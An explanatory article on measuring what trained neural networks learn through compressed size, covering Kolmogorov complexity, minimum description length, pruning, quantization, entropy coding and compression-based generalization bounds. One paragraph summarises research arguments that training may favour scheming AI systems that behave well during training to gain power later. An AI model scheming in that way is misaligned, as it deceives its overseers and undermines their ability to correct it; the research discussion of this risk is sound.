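# Compressed size as a measure of how much a trained neural network has learned

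## Description length and what it could say about a trained network

A trained neural network consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. A network with seven billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 14 gigabytes. Engineers routinely shrink such files to a fraction of their size with little loss in performance by setting some weights to zero (pruning), rounding weights to a few allowed values (quantization), or training a smaller network to imitate the larger one (distillation). A network's compressed size is the number of bits a particular method needs to store a version of it that still works about as well.

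Researchers are interested in this number because the size of the original file, which the designer fixes before training starts, has little to do with what the network learned. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on tasks such as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113. The dimensions they list for the addition network imply roughly 200,000 weights, or over six million bits at 32 bits each. The rule itself, (a+b)%113, fits in nine characters. If the network has learned the rule, nearly all of those bits describe something else, and the difficulty is working out how many bits the learned part needs.

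### Bits and shortest programs

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, and picking one item out of N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits. The description length of an object is the number of bits in a complete description of it, written in a code that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand.

But the two of them can agree on any code, even one in which a single "1" stands for the complete works of Shakespeare, which then take one bit. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently found a way to limit this arbitrariness. According to the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a measure of information and Chaitin an account of randomness. All three used a general-purpose programming language as the code, so any program that prints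 an object x and then stops counts as a description of x. The length of the shortest such program is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x).

A string of 10,000 ones has very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that the length of this program grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Writing the number 10,000 takes 14 bits, and writing a million takes 20. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program is almost certainly a print command followed by the whole string, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in a million has a program more than twenty bits shorter. A long random string with four times as many zeros as ones shrinks to about 72% of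 its length, because a program can exploit the imbalance but not the order of the digits. The digits of π look as patternless as coin tosses, but a very short program can generate them.

### Why compression gives only an upper bound

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could. Then a second program, using it, could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each and print the first whose complexity is at least m. This second program consists of a fixed part, c bits long, and the number m, which takes at most about 2 log₂ m bits to write. If m is a billion and c is 100,000, the second program is about 100,060 bits long, yet it prints a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

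One can still approach K(x) from above by running all possible programs in parallel and recording the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. This length never increases and eventually equals K(x), but nobody can tell when, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print x. Grünwald and Vitányi add that the procedure is far too slow to be useful.

Ordinary compression software gives a practical upper bound on a file's complexity. A file compressed with gzip, together with the code that unpacks it, is a program that prints the original, so the original's complexity is at most their combined length. The same holds for networks, and a better codec (a pair of procedures for compressing and restoring data) gives a tighter bound. The combined length has to include the unpacking code, because otherwise a codec could store a copy of the network in its decompressor and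 "compress" the network to nothing.

A network's compressed size is an upper bound on the length of its shortest description. A large file may just mean that the compressor missed a pattern. For example, gzip needs more than three million bits to store the first million decimal digits of π, which a short program can print. When two networks compress to different sizes, the one with the larger file could therefore still have the shorter description.

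### The additive constant

K(x) depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that the complexities they assign to any string differ by at most C. To prove this, we can put a Java compiler written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program that prints x. The result is a LISP program that prints x and is longer than the Java program by the length of the compiler, which doesn't depend on x.

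A compiler of a hundred thousand bits hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it can dominate the result for a short one. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory inherently asymptotic and regard a claim that one particular string has complexity b as not very meaningful. Comparing two objects is also unreliable when the difference is small, because changing the language can shift the gap by as much as twice the constant. If one object takes 300 bits in some language, another takes 350, and the constant is 2,000 bits, their order may be reversed in a second language.

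C also has no upper limit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that one can always construct a language that gives a favoured object the code "0" and all its rivals extremely long codes. Most people would call such a language unreasonable, but they describe what makes a language reasonable as a long-standing open problem. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, still gives dependence on the language as the main limitation of Solomonoff's theory. He mentions one proposed repair, in which programs can consult all pre-existing information and only what they add to it is counted.

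### Two-part codes and the minimum description length principle

Kolmogorov complexity concerns a single string. Judging a model of some data requires weighing the model's complexity against how well it fits, and the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, measures both in bits. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), its core idea is that the shortest description of the data gives the best explanation of them.

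The most direct way to apply description length is a two-part code. A sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, both have a list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She first sends a model H, which takes L(H) bits, and then sends the answers D in a code that uses the model, which takes L(D|H) bits. She chooses the model that minimises the sum L(H) + L(D|H). If the model assigns probabilities to answers, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H). An answer takes one bit if the model gave it a probability of one half, ten bits if the probability was 1/1,024, and none if the probability was 1. Up to the choice of logarithm, this is the loss that language models and classifiers minimise in training. Ordinary training therefore shortens the data part of the message but does not penalise the length of the model part.

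The addition task makes a convenient example. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and each answer is one of 113 values, which takes 6.82 bits. Here is what Alice would pay for each way of sending all the answers, if a character costs eight bits:

| What Alice sends | Model part (bits) | Data part (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers, with no model | 0 | 87,087 | 87,087 |
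| A lookup table of all answers | 87,087 | 0 | 87,087 |
| The rule (a+b)%113 | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| The rule, when 128 of the answers are wrong | 72 | about 2,630 | about 2,700 |

The lookup table fits the data perfectly but doesn't shorten the total description, because, as DeMoss and colleagues observe, it only moves the bits from the data to the model. The table also grows with every new pair. They trained their addition networks on one fifth of the pairs. A table of those pairs would take about 17,400 bits and have no entries for the rest, whereas the rule takes 72 bits for any number of pairs.

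In the last row, one per cent of the answers are corrupted. Alice can still send the rule and then list the exceptions, each of which takes about 13.6 bits to locate and 6.8 bits to correct. A more complicated model that got some of the exceptions right would shorten the message only if it saved more bits on the list than it added to the model. This is how the principle guards against overfitting. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of fitting a curve to n points. A polynomial of degree n−1 can always pass through them exactly, but its many coefficients take more bits to describe than the perfect fit saves, so a simpler curve that misses the points slightly gives a shorter total description.

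L(H) depends on the choice of code. Grünwald calls this version of the principle crude because the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, and the principle doesn't specify which code to use. For a network, Alice has to decide how finely to round each weight and which weight values get short codes. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) prove that there are universal two-part codes, which on any dataset do at least as well as every other two-part code, up to an additive constant. So there is again a constant, which they acknowledge becomes negligible only as the data grow more complex. A strictly universal code also requires unlimited computing resources, which no actual network has.

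### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

People mean at least four different things when they speak of the size or complexity of what a network has learned.

The simplest measure of a network's description length is the size of its weight file, which is the number of weights times the bits for each. Running an ordinary compressor over the file gives a hardly more informative measure. DeMoss and colleagues tried this with bzip2 throughout training, and the compressed size stayed almost flat while their networks went from memorising the training examples to solving the task in general. They attribute this to noise. Weights start out as random numbers, training adds more randomness, and random bits do not compress.

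A separate quantity is the length of the shortest description of any network that performs about as well as the original. DeMoss and colleagues define it as the lowest Kolmogorov complexity among all settings of the weights whose loss on the data differs from the original's by less than a tolerance ε. Compressed size is an upper bound on this quantity, but the bound can be very loose. Shaw and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The training objective included the number of bits needed to describe the weights. Starting from random weights, the network learned to answer every training example correctly, with a description of 2.8 million bits. Starting from weights that a compiler had built from a hand-written program, it reached the same perfect score with 870 bits.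 The first figure was a valid upper bound on the shortest description of a network that does as well on those examples, but it was more than three thousand times too high.

The same experiment shows that this quantity differs from the complexity of the input-output function, meaning the network's answers to all possible inputs. The training strings had at most 20 digits. On strings of 21 to 40 digits, the network that started from random weights was right 60% of the time, and the one that started from the compiled weights was always right. If a compressor had replaced the first network with the second, it would have met the tolerance on the training data perfectly, yet the two networks would disagree on four in ten of the longer strings. So a compressed size bounds the complexity of the function that the compressed network computes. It bounds the complexity of the original network's function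 only if the two networks agree on every input, or if the size also includes a list of their disagreements.

A function can be much simpler than the weights that compute it, but never much more complex, because the weights plus the fixed code for running them are already a program for it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a statistical version of this upper bound for the map from inputs to a network's internal representations. The weights can be more complex than the function because many settings of them compute the same function. For example, the units in a layer of 512 hidden units can be reordered without changing any output, yet specifying one particular order takes about 3,900 bits. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard and Wilson, 2026) estimates the complexity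 of rounded weights and finds that it falls as networks learn and rises as they overfit. This result is directly about weights, and applies to functions only through the upper bound. Musat proves a tighter link for transformers that apply the same block repeatedly, with weights at a fixed precision. The smallest weight norm of any such network computing a function f (the sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to a fixed power and measured in steps of the precision) approaches K(f)/log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows. The theorem holds only in the limit and concerns the smallest-norm network for a function, which need not be the one that training finds.

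The last case is the shortest description of a goal that the network pursues, if it pursues one. Even complete knowledge of the input-output function does not determine that goal. Armstrong and Mindermann studied the problem of inferring what a person wants from everything the person does. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward function, which encodes the wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. Preferring simple explanations does not help much, because an agent that competently pursues a reward behaves identically to one that pursues the exact opposite with an exactly inverted planner, and their descriptions differ in length by only a few bits.

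Some AI safety researchers nonetheless care most about the network's goal. In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argued that training may favour algorithms that take little code to write down. He argued that this may favour schemers, systems that behave well in training to keep or gain power for other ends later, because a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, including a very simple one. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that one can ignore the additive constant in such an argument. He roughly estimates that a simpler goal would save at most fifty parameters in a model with a trillion.

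## How a trained network is compressed and its bits counted

To send Bob a neural network, Alice has to describe every weight it uses. They can agree beforehand on the network's layout and the program that runs it, so an uncompressed message is a list of weights at 16 or 32 bits each. Every compression method shortens this list by exploiting some redundancy in it, but also adds something Bob needs to reconstruct the weights, such as a table of allowed values or a list of positions. These additions count towards the total, as does the unpacking code.

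### Pruning

Many weights in a trained network contribute almost nothing to its output. Pruning sets them to zero so that Alice can skip their values. Han, Mao and Dally (2015), in *Deep Compression*, removed every weight smaller than a threshold and then trained the rest further to recover the lost accuracy. They kept 11% of the 61 million weights in AlexNet, an image classifier.

Bob also has to know which weights Alice kept. Suppose a network has one million weights at 32 bits each, and Alice prunes 90% of them and stores the other 100,000 in 4 bits each. The stored values take 400,000 bits. Alice also sends a mask, a string of one million binary digits that marks each weight as kept or pruned. Since only one in ten weights is kept, an ideal code uses log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits for each kept position and log₂(10/9) = 0.15 bits for each pruned one, or about 469,000 bits in total. The values and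 mask together take 869,000 bits, about 37 times less than the original 32 million. Leaving out the mask would raise the reported compression factor to 80.

Real formats have a similar overhead for recording positions. Han and colleagues stored the distance from each kept weight to the next, and inserted a dummy zero wherever the distance was too large for the bits allotted to it. In the final AlexNet file, each kept weight took 4 bits for its value and 3.2 for its position. Pruning whole units would need a much smaller mask, about 470 bits for 1,000 units, but it would give Alice much less choice about which weights to remove.

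### Rounding the weights

Networks rarely need their weights to 16 or 32 bits of precision, so quantization stores them with fewer bits. The simplest version uses a uniform grid. Alice picks a step s, replaces each weight w by the integer q nearest to w/s, and sends q. Bob computes s·q as an approximation of w. With 4 bits there are 16 allowed integers, say from −8 to 7. A single very large weight forces a wide step on all the others, so most software splits each matrix into small groups and gives each group its own step, or scale. These scales also add to the compressed size. Tseng, Chee and colleagues (2024) point out in *QuIP#* that one 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, which makes a 2-bit file an eighth larger.

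The allowed values can be unevenly spaced. Han and colleagues grouped similar weights into k clusters and stored a codebook of k shared values, plus an index into it for each weight. This takes n·log₂ k + k·b bits for n weights, if each shared value has b bits. In the example above, a codebook of 16 values at 32 bits each adds only 512 bits.

Rounding each weight to the nearest grid point minimises the error in the weights, but what matters is the error in the layer's output. Suppose two inputs to a layer always carry the same number. If Alice rounds the first weight up by 0.03, she can lower the second by 0.03 before rounding it, and the two changes cancel. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, do this systematically. They run a few calibration texts through the network, record the inputs X that reach each layer, and look for rounded weights Ŵ that make ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. This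 error is a quadratic function of the weights, so its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H = 2XXᵀ, describes exactly how errors in different weights combine. After rounding a weight w_q to quant(w_q), the algorithm shifts every weight in the same row that it has not yet rounded by

−(w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq · (H⁻¹)_:,q

which is the shift that best compensates for the error. In this way Frantar and colleagues brought models with 175 billion weights down to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours on one graphics processor, with little loss. Earlier methods that worked at this scale just rounded to the nearest value, and stayed accurate only at around 8 bits.

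Alice uses the Hessian and the calibration texts to help choose the integers, but they add nothing to the message because Bob needs only the integers and the scales.

QuIP# uses the same error measure but makes two changes. It first multiplies each weight matrix on both sides by fixed matrices with randomly flipped signs, which spreads outliers over many weights. Bob needs the signs to undo this, but they add less than 0.01 bits per weight. QuIP# then rounds the weights in groups of eight. These groups form a rough ball when plotted as points in eight-dimensional space. Rounding weights one at a time would give a cube-shaped grid, with many points in corners that hardly any weights reach. QuIP# rounds to 65,536 points from the E₈ lattice, which gives the densest packing of equal balls in eight dimensions. Identifying one of these points takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight. The lattice is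 so symmetric that Bob's table of points fits in one kilobyte. AQLM, which learns its codebook, uses a megabyte for every layer.

### Entropy coding

After rounding, some values are much more common than others, so a code that uses the same number of bits for each wastes space. If half the weights round to 0, a quarter to 1 and a quarter to −1, the codewords "0", "10" and "11" take 1.5 bits on average, against 2 for a fixed-width code. The lowest possible average, when the code treats weights as independent draws, is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of weights with each value. Huffman codes come close to it by giving common values short codewords, and arithmetic coding gets closer by encoding the whole sequence as one number.

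Bob needs the table of frequencies to decode the stream. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) give a formula for the total size, including this table, in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. For d weights on L levels with entropy H, the total is at most ⌈d·H⌉ + L·(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits, where each level takes 16 bits for its value and ⌈log₂ d⌉ for its frequency. For the 100,000 surviving weights in the example, everything except the encoded weights takes 530 bits.

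Entropy coding also works on unrounded weights, but it saves less space. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports the entropy of each part of a common 16-bit format. The sign carries about 1 bit of entropy. The exponent, which gives the weight's order of magnitude, takes up 8 bits but has only 2 to 3 bits of entropy. The remaining 7 bits, which store the digits, have 6 to 7 bits of entropy and hardly compress. Lossless entropy coding can therefore only reduce the weights to around 10 to 12 bits each, and going lower requires discarding digits.

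Rounding and coding work best when designed together. In *LazyWeights*, Sanyal, Datta and Chinchali (2026) note that the usual 4-bit quantizers spread weights over all 16 values, which makes sense when every value takes 4 bits but wastes space when common values get shorter codes. They widen the grid step by a factor c, which in theory saves log₂ c bits per weight, and rely on GPTQ to compensate for the extra error. A factor of 1.25 should save 0.32 bits per weight but saved about 0.2 on the language model Phi-3. In *Float8@2bits*, Putzky, Genzel and colleagues (2026) keep the weights in an 8-bit format but choose the scales so that most weights land on a few common values. At about 2 bits per weight, their layers of Llama 2 7B still use 35 distinct values on average, whereas a fixed 2-bit code allows four. "A 2-bit model" can therefore mean one whose weights take only four values or one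 that occupies 2 bits per weight, and only the space occupied bounds description length.

The entropy formula does not account for patterns in the order of the weights, but some codecs do, by adapting their probabilities to the neighbouring weights. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), one of these codecs, DeepCABAC, uses a coder taken from the H.264 and H.265 video standards and became the core of an international standard for compressing networks.

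### Low-rank matrices, random subspaces and distillation

Some methods reduce the number of independent weights instead of the number of bits used for each. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries. If all its rows are weighted sums of the same ten rows, Alice can send it as the product of a 1,000 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 1,000 matrix, which together have 20,000 entries. A Kronecker product similarly builds a large matrix from scaled copies of a small one. In both cases Alice has to send the small matrices and their dimensions.

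Training in a random subspace takes this idea to an extreme. Lotfi and colleagues write all D weights of a network as θ = θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns, and w is a list of only d numbers. Training changes only w. Bob can regenerate θ₀ and P from a random seed of a few dozen bits if he has the same random-number generator, so the message consists of the seed and the rounded, entropy-coded w. Lotfi and colleagues obtained a network for recognising handwritten digits that takes 0.38 kilobytes, compared with 6.23 for the best earlier result of this kind. Because they tried several values of d and several numbers of levels, they also add the bits needed to specify which combination they picked, which is 6 bits for a choice among 64.

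Distillation discards the original weights and trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Bob needs only the student's layout and weights, so neither the teacher nor the training texts add to the bit count. The method can remove redundancy of any kind because the student can compute its answers differently, but it doesn't guarantee how closely the student will match the teacher. Distillation can also be combined with rounding. *QUASAR* (2026) lists a released version of the language model Qwen3.5-4B that its makers distilled onto a 4-bit grid.

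### Loss tolerance and the size-loss curve

Pruning, rounding and distillation all change the network's predictions, so a compressed size depends on how much change one accepts. Sanyal and colleagues fix a loss tolerance and search for the smallest file that stays within it, counting scales, code tables and all other overhead. Without a tolerance, a few lines of code that give every word the same probability would count as an extremely small compressed version of any language model.

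Tseng and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, are an example of such a curve. They measure perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits the model needs to encode each token (a word or piece of a word). The extra bits in the last column follow from the perplexities.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Perplexity | Extra bits per token |
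|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 GB | 5.12 | – |
| 4 | 3.5 GB | 5.19 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2.6 GB | 5.41 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.75 GB | 6.19 | 0.27 |

Removing the first 12 bits from each weight added very little loss, and removing the next two added more than ten times as much. Where to stop depends on the purpose. One option is to choose the file that gives the shortest total in the two-part code from the previous section, assuming that the extra loss on Alice's text is the same as on Wikipedia. Going from 3 bits to 2 shortens the model by seven billion bits but adds 0.19 bits per token, so it reduces the total only for texts shorter than about 36 billion tokens. Going from 4 to 3 reduces the total for texts shorter than about 117 billion. For a trillion tokens the 4-bit file gives the shortest total of the four, and the 16-bit file does so only beyond roughly four trillion. So the best compressed size grows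 with the amount of data, even though the network stays the same.

It also matters how one measures the loss. *EntroPack* (2026) reports the difference between the original and restored weights, GPTQ minimises the change in each layer's output, and Sanyal and colleagues set limits of 1% and 3.5% on the rise in perplexity. A file can pass one test and fail another. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), two small models lost no measurable accuracy on multiple-choice questions at 6 bits per weight, yet changing the order of the options flipped their answers more often with every bit removed. (Which behaviours survive compression is the subject of a later section.)

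Very small tolerances are hard to check because test scores are noisy. Tseng and colleagues find that scores for the same 16-bit model on standard tests can differ by up to 0.5%. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), two 5-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored slightly above the 16-bit original, which the paper treats as possible noise rather than evidence that rounding helps.

### Bit-widths of current open models

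Compressing a large model to 4 bits per weight was a research result in 2022 and is now routine. The loss in performance at each bit width is fairly well known, at least for models small enough for academics to test. Putzky and colleagues describe the loss at 8 bits as negligible. The 5-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were about 65% smaller than the original and matched its performance.

Rounding to 4 bits lowers accuracy by a small but measurable amount. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) rounded only the weights of the same model, and its average score on four tests fell from 79.7% to about 77% in two common 4-bit formats and to between 73.8% and 76.4% in a third. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding lowered scores on questions about Finnish patient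 records from 95.3% to 92.1% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 95.1% to 94.1% for Qwen3-30B. The same study found that an 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-70B scored only 65.1%. An 8-bit format can represent everything a 4-bit one can, so the low score must come from how that version chose its values. A bad result at some bit width therefore doesn't show that the network needs more bits.

Below 4 bits per weight, the choice of method matters a great deal. In *Any-Rate* (2026), a codec tested on four open models with 3 to 14 billion weights keeps an average of 95% of the original accuracy at 3.5 bits and 69% at 2 bits, where perplexity is 1.8 times the original. The entropy-coded files of Sanyal and colleagues, for three models at two tolerances each, take roughly 3.6 to 5.4 bits per weight. So most open models that people now run on their own machines can be compressed to 4 to 5 bits per weight with little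 loss, and to 3 to 3.5 bits with noticeable loss.

### Finished networks and networks trained to be compressible

GPTQ and QuIP# start from an already trained network. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training, so that the network learns weights that still work well after rounding. Some makers of large open models now do this themselves. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, both with most of their weights in 4-bit formats.

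*1-Bit Wonder* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether networks can be quantized to very few bits per weight with almost no loss after quantization-aware training, and it attributes much of the disagreement to how they evaluate the models. It also examines how best to use a fixed amount of memory, since a model with more weights at fewer bits each may perform better than a smaller one at higher precision.

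When compressed size is used to measure what a network has learned, the choice between the two approaches matters more than the number of bits either one saves. Compressing a network after ordinary training gives an upper bound on that network's description length. Training a network under a compression constraint, as the random-subspace method does, shows that some network of that size can do the task, but this may reveal little about the networks people normally train. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, observe that a version of the random-subspace method adapted to language models had produced only models that wrote ungrammatical text. They therefore switched to released Llama models that others had rounded with QuIP# after training, although the compressed sizes were much larger. They use these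 sizes to prove limits on error, as the next section explains.

### Different weights, same function

All the codes so far describe one particular list of weights, including the order of the units in each hidden layer, which makes no difference to the function. For a layer of 1,000 units, encoding the order takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500 bits, that Bob doesn't need. In many networks Alice can also double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it, which gives another list of weights for the same function.

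Bits-back coding recovers this waste. Suppose Alice also has to send a second file. She uses its first 8,500 or so bits to choose one of the 1,000! orders, then sends the units in that order. Bob sorts the units by an agreed rule, sees which order Alice used, and recovers those bits from it. The weights take as much space as before, but Alice no longer has to send that part of the second file separately. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (2024) applies this method to language models pruned in a way that lets their internal coordinates be rotated freely, and saves 3 to 5%.

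The same argument applies to choices that are only nearly equivalent. If Alice doesn't care which of many good weight settings Bob receives, she can use other data to pick one. With a distribution Q over good settings and an agreed code based on a distribution P, the net message length falls to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, a standard measure of how far Q departs from P. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) points out that a popular earlier method was inspired by this figure but didn't try to reach it.

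Alice can also choose an order that helps the codec. In *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression*, Lamaakal (2026) reorders units and attention heads so that each layer resembles the one before it. The method then predicts each layer from the previous one, as a video codec predicts frames, and stores the differences. Bob has to restore the original order, so Lamaakal includes the bits that describe the reordering in the file size.

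Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, measured how much an unmodified compressor, Zstandard, gains from a search over equivalent weights. The method tries a change to the weights, checks its effect on the network's outputs, compresses the whole file and keeps the change only if the file got smaller. A toy example shows why this can help. The matrices B = [½ ¼; 1 ½] and A = [2 4; 4 8] have the product [2 4; 4 8], and so do B′ = [1 1; 2 2] and A′ = [1 2; 1 2]. The first pair contains six distinct numbers and has an entropy of 2.5 bits per entry, while the second contains only 1 and 2 and has an entropy of 1 bit per entry.

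The gain from exact equivalence almost disappeared on a real network. For SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million weights, reordering and rescaling that left the sampled outputs exactly unchanged saved 14,416 bytes out of about 208.5 million. The codec only partly explains this. Thirty layers of 1,000 units each would have about 32 kilobytes of ordering information in total, so even a perfect code could have saved little from the order. The search also had to compress the whole file every time, because savings on separate parts did not carry over. When Koike-Akino optimised parts separately, the savings appeared to total 67,971 bytes, but only 6,194 remained once the parts were in a single file.

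The results changed when Koike-Akino let the search alter the outputs slightly. The search could now round off the last few binary digits of some weights and set some of the smallest weights to zero, within a limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new predictions for the next token. This saved up to 20.8% on the same model and 23.4% on one with 360 million weights. Three other compressors, not used in the search, achieved about the same savings on the final files. At a saving of 20.7%, the smaller model's perplexity on a word-prediction test rose by 0.35%, but saving another 0.13 percentage points raised it by 3.9%. Even at its smallest, that model's file takes almost 10 bits per weight, more than twice as much as a typical 4-bit version, though its predictions also change very little.

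Koike-Akino also tried the exact method on low-rank updates to a network. The factors of such an update can undergo any invertible change of coordinates without changing their product, so the method has many equivalent versions to choose from. It saved 857 bytes out of 4.29 million. On a small synthetic example whose coordinates Koike-Akino had scrambled, it removed 55.5% of the file. The method can therefore find this kind of redundancy when it exists, but ordinary training seems to leave little of it in a form that Zstandard can use.

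## What a small compressed size proves about performance on new data

A network that correctly names the digit in each of 60,000 handwritten examples may have memorised the answers. Each answer is one of ten digits and takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so the full list takes about 199,000 bits. If the network compresses to 8,000 bits, it can't contain that list. It must use some regularity in the images, and a regularity that holds for 60,000 images probably holds for new images from the same source. A generalization bound makes this argument exact. It is a proved upper limit on a network's error on new data, calculated from its error on the training data and a measure of its complexity, here the compressed size. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no lower than the error from random guessing.

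### Deriving the bound

Suppose the n training examples are drawn independently from the same source as the new data. Let R̂(h) be the share of training examples that a network h gets wrong, and R(h) the probability that it gets a new example wrong.

Take first a network that somebody fixed before seeing any examples. Each example is then like a toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the sample makes the network look much better than it is:

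P(R(h) > R̂(h) + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

If we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for t, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the training error by at most √(ln(1/δ)/2n). With 60,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this bound is half a percentage point.

But training uses the examples to choose a network that does well on them, which makes a misleadingly good result more likely. One person who tosses a fair coin ten times has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten heads, but among a thousand such people, the chance that at least one does is 62%. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. We can therefore divide δ among all possible networks, so that each network's share limits the chance that its performance on the examples is misleading. A network with a codeword of ℓ(h)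 bits gets the share δ·2^(−ℓ(h)), so short codewords get large shares. Equal shares would all be tiny, because there are so many networks.

These shares add up to at most δ if no codeword is the beginning of another, which Bob needs anyway to know where a message ends. If he tosses a fair coin and writes down the results until they spell a codeword, he produces the codeword of h with probability 2^(−ℓ(h)). He can't produce two codewords in one attempt, so these probabilities add up to at most one, and the shares to at most δ. An ordinary file doesn't mark its own end, so Lotfi and colleagues add about 2 log₂ ℓ bits for this, or 26 bits for a file of 8,000 bits.

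Putting the share δ·2^(−ℓ(h)) in place of δ in the first step gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network that the code can describe satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ℓ(h)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Since this holds for all the networks at once, it holds for whichever one training found, however training found it. The proof requires Alice and Bob to agree on the code before they see the data. Otherwise Alice could train a network and then assign it the codeword "1". If they agreed beforehand, the unpacking code and the network's layout don't count toward the compressed size, unlike in Kolmogorov complexity, because the proof uses only the fact that the shares add up to at most δ.

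For 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the formula gives these values:

| Compressed size | Added to the training error | Limit on the true error if the training error is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 bits (1 kB) | 0.22 | 9% |
| 80,000 bits (10 kB) | 0.68 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 bits (125 kB) | 2.40 | over 99.9% |

The last column uses a sharper first step than Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when a network gets every training example right. A network with true error p gets all n examples right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to δ·2^(−ℓ(h)) gives the limit on p. With either first step, the bound is vacuous at a million bits, which makes sense because a million bits could hold the list of answers five times over.

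The added term in the general formula reaches 1 when the compressed size is about 2.9 bits per training example. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the term if the compressed size stays the same. The confidence level matters little, since raising it from 95% to 99.9999% has the same effect as adding about 16 bits to the compressed size.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in 1999 (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), apply to a distribution Q over networks instead of a single one. To classify an image, one draws a network at random from Q. A second distribution P, called the prior, takes the place of the code, and one has to choose it before seeing the data. In the version that Lotfi and colleagues give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every Q,

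average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

where both averages are over networks drawn from Q. The KL divergence here is the net message length that bits-back coding achieves, in units of about 1.44 bits. If P gives each network the probability 2^(−ℓ(h)) and Q puts all its weight on one network, the divergence is ℓ(h)·ln 2 and the formula is almost the same as the earlier one. If Q spreads over many networks that all do well, the divergence is smaller.

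### Bounds for image classifiers

Older bounds that depended on the number of weights were useless for networks with more weights than training examples. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for such networks. Dziugaite and Roy trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to tell whether a digit is below 5. They then replaced each weight with a bell curve and adjusted the curves' centres and widths to minimise the bound. Wider curves lower the KL divergence but raise the training error.

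The resulting bounds on the error rate were 16 to 22%, while the randomised networks got about 3% of held-out images wrong. For a network with 471,000 weights, the KL divergence was about 7,400 bits, compared with 15 million bits to store the same weights at 32 bits each. Dziugaite and Roy also trained a network of that size on random labels. Its KL divergence was about 290,000 bits, and the bound was vacuous, as any valid bound must be when there is nothing to learn.

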